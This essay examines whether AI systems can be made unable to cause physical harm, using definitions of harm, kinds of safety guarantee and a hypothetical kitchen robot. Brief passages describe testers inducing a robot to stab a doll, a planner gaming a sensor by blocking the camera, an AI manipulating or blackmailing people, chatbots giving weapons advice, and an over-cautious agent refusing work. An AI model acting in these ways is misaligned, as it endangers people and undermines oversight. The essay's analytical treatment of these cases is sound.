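# Can AI systems be built so that they cannot cause physical harm?

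## What the question asks

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now steer cars, move robot arms and answer questions about medicines, and people can get hurt in each case. A car can hit a pedestrian, and a person who follows bad advice about a dose can end up in hospital. Physical harm means the injury, illness or death of a person, whether a machine causes it directly or it happens through other people or devices.

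People often ask why engineers do not simply build AI systems that cannot hurt anyone. "Cannot" may mean several things, and engineers can achieve some of them far more easily than others.

### From a model's output to a physical effect

The core of a present-day AI system is a trained model, a very large mathematical function whose internal numbers its developers have adjusted, using many examples, until its outputs are useful. On its own, the model only turns numbers into other numbers. Software around it converts those numbers into words on a screen, a web search or a command to a machine. The machine carries out the command through an actuator, a part such as a motor, valve or heater that turns a signal into a physical effect.

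Many recent robots run on a vision-language-action model. According to the review *Vision Language Action Models in Robotic Manipulation* (2025), such a model takes in an image of the scene, an instruction in ordinary language and the robot's state (such as the angles of its joints), and produces a path for the robot to follow. Some designs do all of this in a single model. In others, according to *VLAMotor* (2026), a planning model breaks the task into basic actions and a second model turns each action into motor commands.

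Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses the divided design. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) describes how its models handle the instruction "Pack the suitcase for a trip to London". The planning model looks up the traveller's itinerary and the weather forecast, then tells the action model to pack the rain jacket. The action model splits that task into steps of a few seconds each, such as picking the jacket up from the wardrobe, and sometimes splits those into motions as small as closing the gripper. Programmers did not write these steps beforehand, so they had no list of them to check.

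The two models can be supplied separately. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presents a planning model that can pass the motor work to any action model a developer connects to it. The models can also run outside the robot. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the model of the same name in November. It runs on cloud servers, so its commands arrive with some delay, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*.

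A chatbot has no actuators of its own. Its text has a physical effect when a reader acts on it, or when other software passes it to a device.

Most of the difficulties appear in the hypothetical case of a kitchen robot arm, directed by a general AI model, that cuts vegetables and hands things to people. In July 2026 The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* described such machines as "still far from ready for the home", but the component abilities exist. In *Vela* (2026), a two-armed robot picked up a potato and a grater, grated the potato into water, put the tools back and strained out the shreds, with each of the four stages scored over ten trials. Ten trials can show that a robot is able to grate a potato, but they are far too few to show how often it would injure someone.

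### Three meanings of "cannot"

If the maker of the kitchen arm claims that it cannot cut a person, the maker may mean that it *will not*. That is a claim about disposition, which is what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. Training has shaped the model to keep the blade away from hands and refuse dangerous requests, but the arm is still strong enough, and the knife sharp enough, to cut someone.

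Or the maker may mean that the arm is *unable* to cause physical harm. That is a claim about capability, meaning what a system can bring about if it, or someone using it, tries. A model that has only learned to stir soup may have no skill with a knife. But the claim is demanding because it also covers what users try, so it must still hold if an owner tapes a knife to the gripper.

The remaining possibility is that something *outside the model* prevents the harm. This may be a physical limit built into the machine, such as a weak motor or a mechanical stop, that holds whatever the AI commands. It may also be a safety controller, a simpler, separately checked component that can block or replace the AI's commands while the machine runs. The line between this case and inability depends on what counts as the system, since a weak motor is outside the model but leaves a robot arm as a whole unable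 to push hard.

Writers on advanced AI draw similar distinctions. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* summarises the philosopher Nick Bostrom as separating capability control, which restricts what an AI can do regardless of its motives, from motivation selection, which shapes those motives. Capability control includes both inability and outside restraint. *Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to arguing that an AI system is safe enough to use, treats these two separately. In an "inability" argument, the developer claims that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. In a "control" argument, the developer claims that it could not do so given the control measures around it. In a "trustworthiness" argument, the developer accepts that the system could do substantial harm but claims that it behaves well regardless. These arguments concern catastrophes, but the same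 division applies to smaller physical harms. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expected developers to rely on inability arguments at first and to lose that option as their systems grew more capable. For physical harm, an inability argument already fails for a robot arm that slices carrots, because the arm can also cut a finger.

One experiment shows why it matters what "cannot" means. Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii*, a Romanian news report, describes research by Robocurve in which a robot faced a baguette and a doll that stood in for a baby, and was told to stab the object that was not the bread. Testers got robots to try to stab the doll. The model's disposition to avoid harm failed, the robot was capable of the action, and nothing outside the model intervened. A mechanical stop would have worked regardless of how the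 testers worded the request.

### Putting the demand exactly

An engineer needs a specification to check any such claim, meaning an exact statement of what the system must or must not do. For the kitchen arm, the specification might be that the blade never moves faster than a tenth of a metre per second while any part of a person is within half a metre of it. This is much narrower than "the arm hurts nobody", largely because harm is hard to define.

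The engineer also needs a world model, a mathematical description of how the surroundings respond to the system's actions. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that without one, an engineer can check what a system outputs for a given input but not what happens next. The kitchen arm's world model would cover how a carrot rolls, how far the blade travels after the motor cuts out, and how quickly a hand can cross the chopping board. Hands are hard to model because nobody can predict a person precisely. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing a set of possible behaviours and requiring the specification to hold for all of them. A world model for a chatbot is harder still, because whether a piece of advice injures anyone may depend on unrecorded facts about the reader's body, house or tools.

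Verification means showing, by proof, test or inspection, that the system meets its specification, but it cannot show that the specification was the right one. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, borrow a textbook example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to clean up as much dirt as possible. The robot meets this specification by repeatedly emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt. The specification should have been about how clean the floor is.

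Finally, any verification applies to a deployment, which is one copy of a system in use, with its own hardware, tools, settings, users and surroundings. The same robot arm is one deployment in a canteen with trained cooks and another in a flat with a toddler. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) explain in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that a robot's safety depends on its task, its environment and what people do around it. The international standard for industrial robot installations, ISO 10218-2, has reflected this since 2025. Engineers can now verify only an application, and no longer the robot itself, as "collaborative", meaning fit for work alongside people.

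### What a guarantee contains

A guarantee is a justified claim that, under stated assumptions A, a stated harm H will happen no more often than a stated rate R. For a proof, R is zero, and Russell and colleagues give the form as "If environment satisfies assumptions φ then behavior satisfies requirements ψ." They add that a verified system can still go wrong if the assumptions are false in the real world or the requirements permit something nobody wanted. For example, the assumptions behind a proof about the kitchen arm's blade speed are false if a tea towel hides a hand from the camera. The arm could also meet the speed requirement and still hand somebody a knife with the blade first.

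Guarantees vary widely in strength. The strongest is a yes-or-no proof. Russell and colleagues give the example of seL4, the core program of an operating system, which its developers checked mathematically against a formal specification. Even a proof like this depends on assumptions, including assumptions about hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware they run on.

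The next kind of guarantee is a proved upper bound on a probability. Suppose two sensors each miss an obstacle at most once in n times. If their failures are independent, both miss it at most once in n² times, or once in a million when n is a thousand. This bound depends on the failures being independent. If steam from a saucepan fogs both sensors at once, the joint failure rate can be as high as one in a thousand, in which case the second sensor adds no protection.

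A statistical estimate from tests is weaker, because it uses past results to predict what will happen in untested cases. Dalrymple and colleagues reason that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver having to step in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, provided driving conditions stay the same. They doubt that conditions will stay the same, because other drivers may grow more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them. Test results can change greatly with conditions. Știrile ProTV reports that Robocurve's robots exceeded the accepted risk threshold in 27 percent of tests, and in 88 percent after the researchers deliberately blurred the camera images.

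The weakest kind of guarantee is a developer's assurance. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes models that detect people entering a robot's working area and are designed to stop work when this happens. It adds that the feature "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system" and leaves safe use to the customer. The statement is candid and may well be true, but it hardly counts as a guarantee because it gives no rate of success or failure and no list of conditions under which the feature works.

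For the kitchen arm, the four might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Strength | Assumptions A | Harm H | Rate R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no proof | Motors, brakes and hand sensor work as their makers state | Blade moves faster than the limit near a person | Zero |
| Proved bound | Each of two sensors misses at most 1 hand in 1,000, independently | A hand reaches the blade and both sensors miss it | 1 in 1,000,000 approaches |
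| Estimate from tests | Future kitchens and users resemble those in a trial of 30,000 hours without a cut | A cut that breaks the skin | Below 1 in 10,000 hours, with 95 percent confidence |
| Developer's assurance | Unstated | "Accidents" | Unstated |

The proof has the best rate in the table, but its H is a speed rather than an injury. The test estimate's rate is much worse, though its H is what the owner cares about. A comparison should therefore consider what each figure counts as well as the strength of the evidence. For example, UA.News reports that robots running Gemini Robotics 2.5 handled car parts in Mercedes-Benz factories with a 96 percent success rate. That figure measures finished tasks, so it can't be used to calculate an injury rate.

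Doubt about the assumptions also lowers the rate that a proof can guarantee. In a simple case from Dalrymple and colleagues, a proof covers n steps of a system's operation, and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The system then meets its specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If the kitchen arm takes ten steps a second and ε is one in a million, even a flawless proof guarantees only about a 96.5 percent chance that the arm meets its specification for an hour, or 36,000 steps.

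### The machine left switched off

There is one easy way to get a very strong guarantee. A robot could avoid unsafe behaviour "trivially", as Zanella and colleagues observe of the industrial standards, if its owner kept it switched off. The kitchen arm without power cuts nobody, and the proof needs hardly any assumptions about people, carrots or cameras. (It does need a careful H. Zanella and colleagues also ask what a stationary robot could do if a person ran into it, and the answer is nothing.)

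A robot that is switched off does no useful work. Zanella and colleagues cite studies in which people and robots working together cut the time for a production cycle by up to half compared with people alone, and that gain depends on the robot running. People also accept failure rates above zero in other technologies. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better theory later brought failures below 0.4 percent per decade, and people cross bridges routinely despite the remaining risk. Haider, who holds that complete control of a superintelligent AI is impossible in principle, likewise recommends accepting a small error rate and managing the risk.

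The question is therefore how useful a system can remain, and under which guarantee. There are many options between switching the kitchen arm off and leaving it unrestricted. Its owner can lock it in a cage, where it can still chop but can't hand anything to people, or take away the knife, so that it can hand things over but not chop. Slowing it down preserves both jobs but makes them take longer. An owner who wants both done at a reasonable speed has to let a moving arm and a sharp blade come within reach of a person, and must then accept either a rate of harm above zero or a guarantee that depends on more assumptions.

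## What counts as physical harm

A guarantee about the kitchen arm has to define a harm H precisely enough for an engineer to tell whether a given event is a case of H. "Injury, illness or death of a person" settles most events. But people may disagree about whether the arm harmed somebody who trips over its base, or who burns a hand on a hob that the arm could have switched off, even though the injury is clear in both cases. The definition therefore has to cover the link between the machine's behaviour and the injury, as well as the injury itself.

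### Injury and inaction

The best-known rule against harm by machines is Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, from his 1942 short story "Runaround". It forbids robots from injuring people or, by doing nothing, letting them come to harm. Robots must obey orders and protect themselves only when this does not conflict with the First Law.

The clause about inaction covers far more than the rest of the law. A robot can avoid injuring people by not taking certain actions, but harm through inaction includes every accident the robot could have prevented. The clause also lets people steer the robot by taking risks. The Conversation's *Asimov's laws of robotics aren't the moral guidelines they appear to be* recounts how a robot in "Runaround" circles endlessly, caught between an order to fetch selenium and a gas that threatens to destroy it. Its human companions break the deadlock by putting themselves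 in danger and telling the robot that they will die without the selenium.

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, tried to write a usable version of the law for software agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks on a computer. In one of their examples, an agent told to free up disk space does so by deleting irreplaceable files. They let the owner use two kinds of instruction to list conditions that the agent must protect, rather than defining harm in general.

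The stricter instruction, "dont-disturb", takes a condition C, such as "every file either still exists or has a copy on tape". A plan satisfies it if everything that met C at the start still meets C after each step. The agent does not have to repair existing violations. The milder instruction, "restore", only requires the agent to put things back by the end of the plan, and a direct order can override it, though no order can override "dont-disturb". Before adding an action to a plan, the planner checks each of the action's effects against each protected condition. If it finds a conflict, it can add a step to prevent it, such as copying the file to tape first, or drop the action and look for an alternative.

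The method works only if the agent knows the starting situation completely, its actions always have the predicted effects, and nothing else changes the world while it plans and acts. These conditions can nearly hold for a computer's disk that nobody else is using, but they fail in a kitchen, where someone may put a hand on the chopping board after the robot arm has checked its plan.

Weld and Etzioni also considered requiring the agent to prevent harm by other people as well as avoid causing harm itself. They concluded that any attempt to formalise this half of Asimov's law is "fraught with difficulties" when the agent lacks complete information. Such an agent might refuse useful work and spend all its time checking for dangers. A workable definition has to specify the few omissions that count as harm.

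### Harm as a shortfall from a default

One way to do this is to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. On the account of harm that most philosophers start from, an action harms a person if that person would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into a formula. They replaced "without it" by a default action, a baseline that whoever applies the definition has to choose. Leaving out background circumstances, the harm done by action a with outcome y is:

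h(a, y) = Σ P(y* | a, y) × max{0, U(ā, y*) − U(a, y)}

Here ā is the default action and U is utility, a measure of how well off the person is. The sum runs over every outcome y* that the default action might have produced, and P(y* | a, y) is the probability that it would have produced y*, given the actual action a and outcome y. The "max" sets a term to zero if the person would have been no better off under the default action, so the chance that they would have been worse off cannot cancel the chance that they would have been better off. An action's expected harm, calculated in advance, is the average of h over its possible outcomes.

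The main example is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and has no effect on the other 40 percent, half of whom recover anyway, so 80 percent survive. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills the other 20 percent through an allergic reaction. If U is 1 for survival and 0 for death, and the default is no treatment, expected harm is the probability that a patient dies after treatment but would have lived without it. For treatment 1 this is zero, because everyone who dies would also have died untreated. For treatment 2, half of the 20 percent who die would have recovered untreated, so the harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Among 1,000 patients, 200 die under either treatment, but treatment 2 kills 100 who would otherwise have lived.

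The figure of 0.1 is correct only if the allergy is unrelated to a patient's ability to recover untreated. If the allergy affected only people who would have died anyway, the harm would be zero, and if it affected only people who would have recovered, the harm would be 0.2. A trial would show 80 percent survival in all of these cases. Richens and colleagues therefore hold that nobody can calculate harm from outcome statistics alone, without a causal model that describes which factors produce which results. A guarantee that limits harm in this sense needs such a model too.

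The distinction can change a decision considerably. Richens and colleagues applied their formula to a model of the drug aripiprazole built from clinical trials, with a dose of zero as the default. Choosing a lower dose than the one with the greatest average effect could cut expected harm by 90 percent while reducing the effect by only 2 percent.

The default action also determines which omissions count as harm. Suppose a patient with the same disease goes untreated and dies. If a passing stranger with no duty of care chose not to help, the natural default is not treating. The stranger's action matches the default, so the harm is zero. If a doctor failed to give treatment 1 when clinical guidelines required it, the default is treatment 1, and the harm is 0.6, the chance that the treatment would have cured this patient. The difference comes entirely from a judgement about who owed the patient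 what, which cannot be derived from the formula. Richens and colleagues leave the choice of default to whoever applies the formula, as researchers already choose what to compare a new treatment with.

### Harm as causing a bad outcome

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) instead compares the actual outcome with a default utility, a baseline level of well-being. Under its definition, an action harms a person if the outcome is worse for them than the default utility and the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. The action *strictly* harms the person if, in addition, the alternative would have left them at least as well off.

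Beckers and colleagues use a broader test for causation than the usual "but-for" test, under which an action causes an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. They also allow some other facts to stay as they actually were when we imagine the alternative. They illustrate this with a self-driving car that detects a stationary vehicle eight seconds ahead. Its passenger, Bob, would need up to ten seconds to take over, so the car steers into the safety fence and injures him. Hitting the vehicle would have injured him much more severely.

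Suppose Bob's utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the vehicle, and the default utility is 1. If the car had not steered, his utility would have been 0. But if one holds fixed the fact that the car never hit the vehicle, he would have been unhurt without the steering. Steering therefore caused his injury and harmed him, but it did not strictly harm him, because doing nothing would have been worse. Bob replies that he could have avoided both crashes if the car had alerted him. If he is right and the model includes an alert as one of the car's options, the car strictly harmed him. Applying the definition shows that Bob and the manufacturer disagree about what the car could have done, but it does not settle the dispute.

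With "do nothing" as the default action, the formula of Richens and colleagues gives zero harm in this case. They also offer a version that ignores some of an action's effects. If it ignores the avoided crash, the harm is 0.5. They think people sometimes mean an action's overall effect and sometimes its direct effect, so one formula cannot cover both. Beckers and colleagues object that modellers can get the verdict they want by choosing which effects to ignore.

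The definitions also differ in the alternatives they consider. Richens and colleagues compare an action with one default, while *Quantifying Harm* (2022), a companion paper by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, considers every available alternative. By this second definition, treatment 1 in the example of the two treatments also harms patients, because some of those who die would have survived on treatment 2. If the effects are independent, another option would have prevented 160 of the 200 deaths under each treatment. The simple count no longer distinguishes the treatments, although doctors would clearly prefer treatment 1. Richens and colleagues argue that people normally judge the harm of a medicine against no treatment, not against the best choice for each patient.

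Each group has a counterexample to the other's definition. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who prescribes the standard drug to a patient, who then has a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If the default is standard practice, the doctor took the default action, so the harm is zero. The reply is that the default should be "no drug" when the question is what the drug did. Richens and colleagues describe a soldier drowning in a river while two enemy snipers watch. One will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies, as he would have anyway. But if we hold fixed that the first sniper never fired, a rescue would have saved him, so on the causal definition the officer harmed him. Both objections succeed when the default or model is chosen carelessly, but the drowning soldier is harder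 to answer because the verdict follows from the broader test of causation itself.

### Four hard cases

Zanella and colleagues use the case of a person running into a stationary robot to show that defining safety can become a philosophical problem. If the default action is to stand still, the harm is zero because the robot did what the default required. If the robot is on wheels and the default is to get out of people's way, the whole bruise counts as harm. Under the causal definition, harm depends on what the robot could have done. An arm bolted to a table did no harm if none of its movements would have prevented the collision, but a robot that could have rolled aside did harm unless the default utility is lowered to that of a person with a bruise. With that lower default utility, however, if somebody else had pushed the person into the robot, the push would not count as harm either.

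*Emergency braking bruises a passenger and saves a pedestrian.* Both definitions measure harm to one person at a time, so the pedestrian's survival does not cancel the passenger's bruise. On the definition of Richens and colleagues, the default action decides the verdict:

| Default action | If the car brakes | If the car drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Drive on | It harms the passenger | It harms nobody |
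| Brake | It harms nobody | It harms the pedestrian |

If the default action is "drive on", a car that kills the pedestrian counts as causing no harm. On the causal definition, with being unhurt as the default utility for both people, the car harms someone whatever it does, so a specification that forbade all harm would leave it no permitted action. An engineer therefore needs a rule for weighing one person's harm against another's. Beckers and colleagues argue that adding up the harms, weighted by their probabilities, is not always appropriate.

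*A surgeon cuts a patient open to remove a deadly tumour.* Some philosophers define harm as causing a bad state such as pain, disability or death, so they would count a painful cut as harm even if it saves the patient's life. The formula of Richens and colleagues gives zero harm if the cut is compared with no operation, because the patient would have died. If the cut is compared with a keyhole operation that would have worked equally well, the harm is the difference between a large wound and a small one. The causal definition treats the cut like the car's turn into the fence. If we hold fixed that the tumour did not kill the patient, then without the cut the patient would be healthy and have no wound, so the surgeon harmed the patient, but not strictly. A modeller who distinguishes only between "alive" and "dead" will find no harm. Beckers and colleagues accept that the verdict can depend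 on which outcomes the model distinguishes in a similar case, where a rescuer breaks a drowning woman's arm while pulling her out.

*Two heaters leak carbon monoxide into a bedroom, and either leak alone would have killed the person asleep there.* If harm is measured against a default of "switched off", the first heater did none, because the sleeper would have died anyway. The same is true of the second. The causal definition does a little better. It counts the two heaters together as the cause of death and each as "part of a cause", so the pair harmed the sleeper. But neither heater alone caused the death, so each manufacturer could still truthfully claim that its own heater, considered alone, had harmed nobody.

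The verdict changes if one leak kills the sleeper before gas from the other builds up. The causal definition then identifies the heater that killed first, because it lets us hold fixed the fact that the other heater killed no one. The basic formula still gives zero, and Richens and colleagues get the expected answer only with their version that ignores some effects. Beckers and colleagues give a military example with the same structure, in which a drone bombs a refugee camp shortly before rebels would have killed everyone in it.

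### Replacing harm with something measurable

A safety inspector would limit how much gas any one heater may leak, rather than try to settle which heater killed the sleeper. This limit would be low enough that several heaters together are still safe. The limit is a stand-in for harm, and anyone with a gas meter can check it without choosing a default action.

Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that harm cannot be completely specified. Medicine has not managed it "after millennia of effort", so Young sees little hope of doing it for an AI system that works in the open world. Young also gives a mathematical argument. The entropy of what really counts as harm measures how uncertain it is whether a case counts, and the mutual information between what really counts as harm and the specification measures how much of that uncertainty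 the specification removes. Young's theorem is that the mutual information is always smaller than the entropy, so some uncertainty always remains.

This result is weaker than it looks. The difference between the two quantities is, by definition, the uncertainty that remains once the specification is known. The theorem therefore holds only if no specification can settle every case, which Young must assume of ambiguous concepts such as harm. The four cases above make this assumption plausible, but the theorem doesn't show how large the gap is. It could be large or consist of a few rare disputes. Young proposes estimating the uncertainty from how often people disagree about particular cases, such as which patients to treat first in an emergency.

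Dalrymple and colleagues agree that "harm" is vague, but they think a specification can be useful without settling the disputed cases. Engineers routinely write exact requirements for limited properties, such as that a robot avoids collisions. They can also make a requirement deliberately cautious, so that meeting it is sufficient for safety but not necessary. If the kitchen arm's blade stops whenever anything warm comes within half a metre, it will stop for many harmless things, such as a hot saucepan, but nobody has to decide whether a small nick counts as an injury. Similarly, doctors compare the rate of a particular bad outcome in treated patients with that in a control group, which helps them choose between drugs without a complete definition of harm.

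Young's own solution is also a partial specification. It sets physical limits on a machine's speed, force and reach, which Young compares to a circuit breaker. The AI system then doesn't need a definition of harm, but an engineer still has to decide how much force is too much.

The best stand-in for physical harm depends on the setting. For a self-driving car, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest requiring it to drive lawfully and avoid injuring others. For an AI system that designs drugs, they suggest limiting how dangerous its molecules may be. For robots that work beside people, Zanella and colleagues note that someone must first decide whether safety means preventing only injury or also pain. The current standard limits force and pressure on each part of the body, based on the levels at which people begin to feel pain.

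Every stand-in for physical harm leaves some harm out. The limit on the kitchen arm's blade speed allows five centimetres per second, fast enough to cut a fingertip. A limit on force does not cover undercooked chicken or oil on the floor that someone slips on. Neither limit covers inaction, so an arm that stays still while a pan catches fire satisfies both.

A stand-in that tracks harm well in ordinary use can also fail when a powerful planner searches for the best result the stand-in allows. Dalrymple and colleagues connect this with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. Suppose the kitchen arm has to slow down only when its camera detects a hand nearby. A planner searching for the fastest way to chop a carrot may then settle on a posture in which the arm blocks the camera's view of the cook's hands.

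## Why the ability to be useful includes the ability to harm

A limit on speed or force still allows some injuries, so the owner of the kitchen arm might prefer a machine with no ability to injure anyone. A simple argument suggests that such a machine would also be unable to do most of what the owner bought it for:

1. Useful work changes the world by moving matter, releasing energy or informing people who do so.
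2. Whether a given change injures someone depends on the circumstances, and not on the action alone.
3. A general-purpose system meets circumstances that nobody listed in advance.

If all three premises are true, an engineer who removes every ability that could injure someone also removes useful abilities. The engineer can still make harm less severe or less likely.

The same action may injure someone in one circumstance and nobody in another. Removing an ability takes the action away in every circumstance, so an action is safe to keep only if it is harmless in every circumstance the machine may meet. The argument is that hardly any useful action of a general-purpose machine passes this test. A critic can look for useful actions that do pass, let the machine observe its circumstances before choosing an action, or limit the circumstances it may meet until more actions pass.

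### Machines too weak to injure

The property that makes an object useful usually also makes it capable of harm. A blade sharp enough to cut a carrot can cut skin, a hob hot enough to boil water can burn someone, and a van heavy and fast enough to deliver furniture can kill a pedestrian.

Some useful machines are exceptions. A robotic arm that turns the pages of a book for someone who can't use their hands needs very little force, so its motor can be too weak to bruise anyone.

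But a motor that weak can't lift a saucepan or slice bread, which limits its usefulness. A light touch can also release energy stored elsewhere. The page-turner could open a gas tap, tip a glass off a shelf or start a blender while somebody's hand is in it, so its maker has to check everything within reach as well as the motor. If nothing dangerous is within reach, the argument's conclusion is wrong, because the page-turner is useful and can't injure anyone except a toddler who swallows a piece of it.

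*AI Safety Is a Category Error*, an essay on a personal blog, describes a system with only two possible outputs, "HotDog" and "Not HotDog". However intelligent the model inside is, the system can only give one of those two answers, and a wrong answer hurts no one. The essay adds that the risk depends on the stakes of the application. A program that answers only "peanuts" or "no peanuts" also has two outputs, but a wrong answer could kill a diner with an allergy. The hot-dog program is harmless because so little depends on its answer, and few people would pay for it for the same reason.

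### The same stroke of the knife

The motor commands a kitchen robot uses to slice a carrot would also cut a finger, at the same speed and force, if one were on the board instead. An engineer who examines only the knife stroke can't tell whether it will injure someone.

The same is true of orders. In Daily Philosophy's *The Uncontrollability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy imagines a passenger telling a self-driving car to stop. A car that takes the order literally stops in the middle of the highway, while one with some common sense pulls over to the shoulder first.

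Useful information can also be used to cause harm. A parent who wants to store cleaning products safely and a person who wants to make poisonous gas may both ask which products react with each other. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI safety is not a model property* (Berkman Klein Center, 2024) compares trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

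*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, objects that some safety measures make sense in the model, while others belong in the surrounding system or the deployment. The objection is fair, because some actions injure people in almost every circumstance and are hardly ever useful. A kitchen arm doesn't need to throw knives, so removing that ability leaves it just as useful. Developers attempt something similar when they train a model to refuse dangerous requests or remove dangerous knowledge from it. The argument therefore shows only that engineers can't remove *every* harmful ability from a useful machine, though they may still be able to remove many.

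Perception can also make a machine safer without removing its useful actions. Cooks are able to cut their fingers, but they usually avoid it by watching what they are doing. Similarly, a machine that perceived its surroundings well enough could keep its full cutting stroke and hold back whenever a hand was in the way. This is a good approach for machines that have to work near people, but the machine could still cut a finger, so safety depends on how often its perception fails.

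Suppose the arm makes 2,000 strokes a day, a hand is in the way of one stroke in 100, and the camera misses one hand in 10,000. The arm then cuts someone 2,000 × 0.01 × 0.0001 = 0.002 times a day, or once every 500 days. Across 10,000 kitchens, that makes 20 cuts a day. The maker can lower the miss rate by having the arm stop for anything that might be a hand, but the arm will then stop for more carrots. Some dangers also don't show up in a camera image. A hand moving at two metres per second can reach the blade from 40 centimetres away during a stroke that lasts a fifth of a second, and a picture of a bowl of soup doesn't show that a guest is allergic to celery.

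Better perception can also move decisions from the person to the machine. The most perceptive car in Yampolskiy's article stops at the gym without being asked, because it judges that its passenger would benefit from a workout. Yampolskiy argues that people can keep control or give it to AI, but that neither choice provides both control and safety. His argument is persuasive if "safety" means perfection, since people who keep control of their cars sometimes crash. But it doesn't show that a car's injury rate must exceed any particular figure. Yampolskiy thinks the best available outcome is some balance between human control and machine autonomy.

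### Surroundings nobody listed

If an engineer knew every member of C, they could check each action in each circumstance before the machine left the factory. For a general-purpose robot, the list is too long to check. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a kitchen, such as whether the floor is wet or a child is present, give 2²⁰ combinations, more than a million, and there may be other relevant facts that nobody thought to include.

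Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson call for new methods of specifying and testing safe behaviour in "physical AI", which operates directly in the physical world. They also want ways to generate large amounts of simulated and real safety data. More data would cover more of the million combinations, but it can't show that the original list of facts was complete.

In a closed workplace, engineers can sometimes list every circumstance a robot will face. For example, a welding robot may work in a locked cell where the owner decides which parts come in and opening the gate cuts the power. If the gate works, the arm never moves while a person is within reach, so the robot can be strong enough to crush a car door and still be unable to crush a person. The list is complete because the robot's job is narrow, and the owner has given up having it hand anything to a worker. The list must still include times when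 a technician needs the power on to find a fault. A closed cell also protects only the people near it, since a bad weld on a seat-belt anchor can injure a driver years later.

An engineer might avoid the list by having the machine stop whenever it meets something unfamiliar. This works well where stopping is harmless, but badly for a car on a highway or a robot arm holding a pan of hot oil over somebody's feet. The machine can also misjudge whether a situation is unfamiliar.

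The conclusion therefore applies to a machine if its work can injure someone through force, heat or its consequences, if people may be nearby, and if its makers can't list all the surroundings it may work in. A delivery van, a robot that lifts hospital patients and the kitchen arm meet all three conditions, while the page-turner, the hot-dog program and the welding robot each fail at least one.

For machines of this kind, the remaining options are to make injuries less severe or less frequent. A shallower blade may cause a cut instead of an amputation, and a better sensor makes both less frequent. The loss of usefulness can be small, as it was with the lower drug dose in the model of Richens and colleagues. A kitchen arm may also be made safer with little loss of usefulness, and nothing in the argument suggests otherwise.

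### An AI with no body

The first premise covers chatbots because it includes informing people who then act, even though a chatbot itself moves nothing beyond the electrons in its computers. Advice about a dose is useful because somebody may take the dose, and it can injure them for the same reason. Some text, such as a poem or a joke, is valuable even if nobody acts on it. A chatbot that produced only such text would seldom injure anyone, but most people want more from a chatbot.

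The most direct way for text to cause injury is through advice that somebody follows. IBM's *Physical harm risk for AI* warns that people who blindly follow a model's advice may harm themselves. This can happen without anyone intending it, for example if a model doesn't mention that two medicines are dangerous together.

An AI can also use text to get people to do physical work for it. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that an AI could pay, blackmail, trick or ask people to help it, much as crime bosses have run their organizations from prison. Its examples include a language model whose output drew hundreds of people to a Halloween parade that did not exist, although nobody had told the model to gather a crowd. Persuading someone to do something dangerous or criminal is much harder than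 getting them to attend a parade.

A third way a model can cause physical harm is through connected machines. Software can pass a model's text to a heating system or a door lock, and robots with a separate planning model already turn its written instructions into movements. According to the same page, an AI with internet access can do anything that a remote worker or hacker could do from a computer. This would be true only if the AI also had the necessary skills.

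Finally, an AI or its user can order materials and services. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), which summarises New York Times reporting, notes that companies sell synthetic DNA and that customers can outsource parts of their laboratory work. Chatbots can help coordinate the steps. Suppliers can interrupt this route by checking who is ordering what, regardless of what the model writes. Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* (November 2026) lists a report in *Science* that the United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA.

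Useful and harmful abilities can also be closely linked in biology. SFist reports that Stanford researcher Brian Hie used an AI system called Evo to design a virus that attacks harmful bacteria. According to Hie, newer versions of Evo can generate proteins that could help fight cancer, but these versions could also create new toxins. Experts who had tested chatbots said that several gave detailed advice on turning pathogens into weapons. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that such answers reflect public information and do not enable real-world harm. Other experts said that an attack would still take considerable expertise.

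### A trial in a real laboratory

The companies' reply, like the definition of harm used by Richens and colleagues, relies on a comparison with a default. If people could do just as much with a search engine, the chatbot has added nothing. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised controlled trial that made this comparison by choosing at random who got the help.

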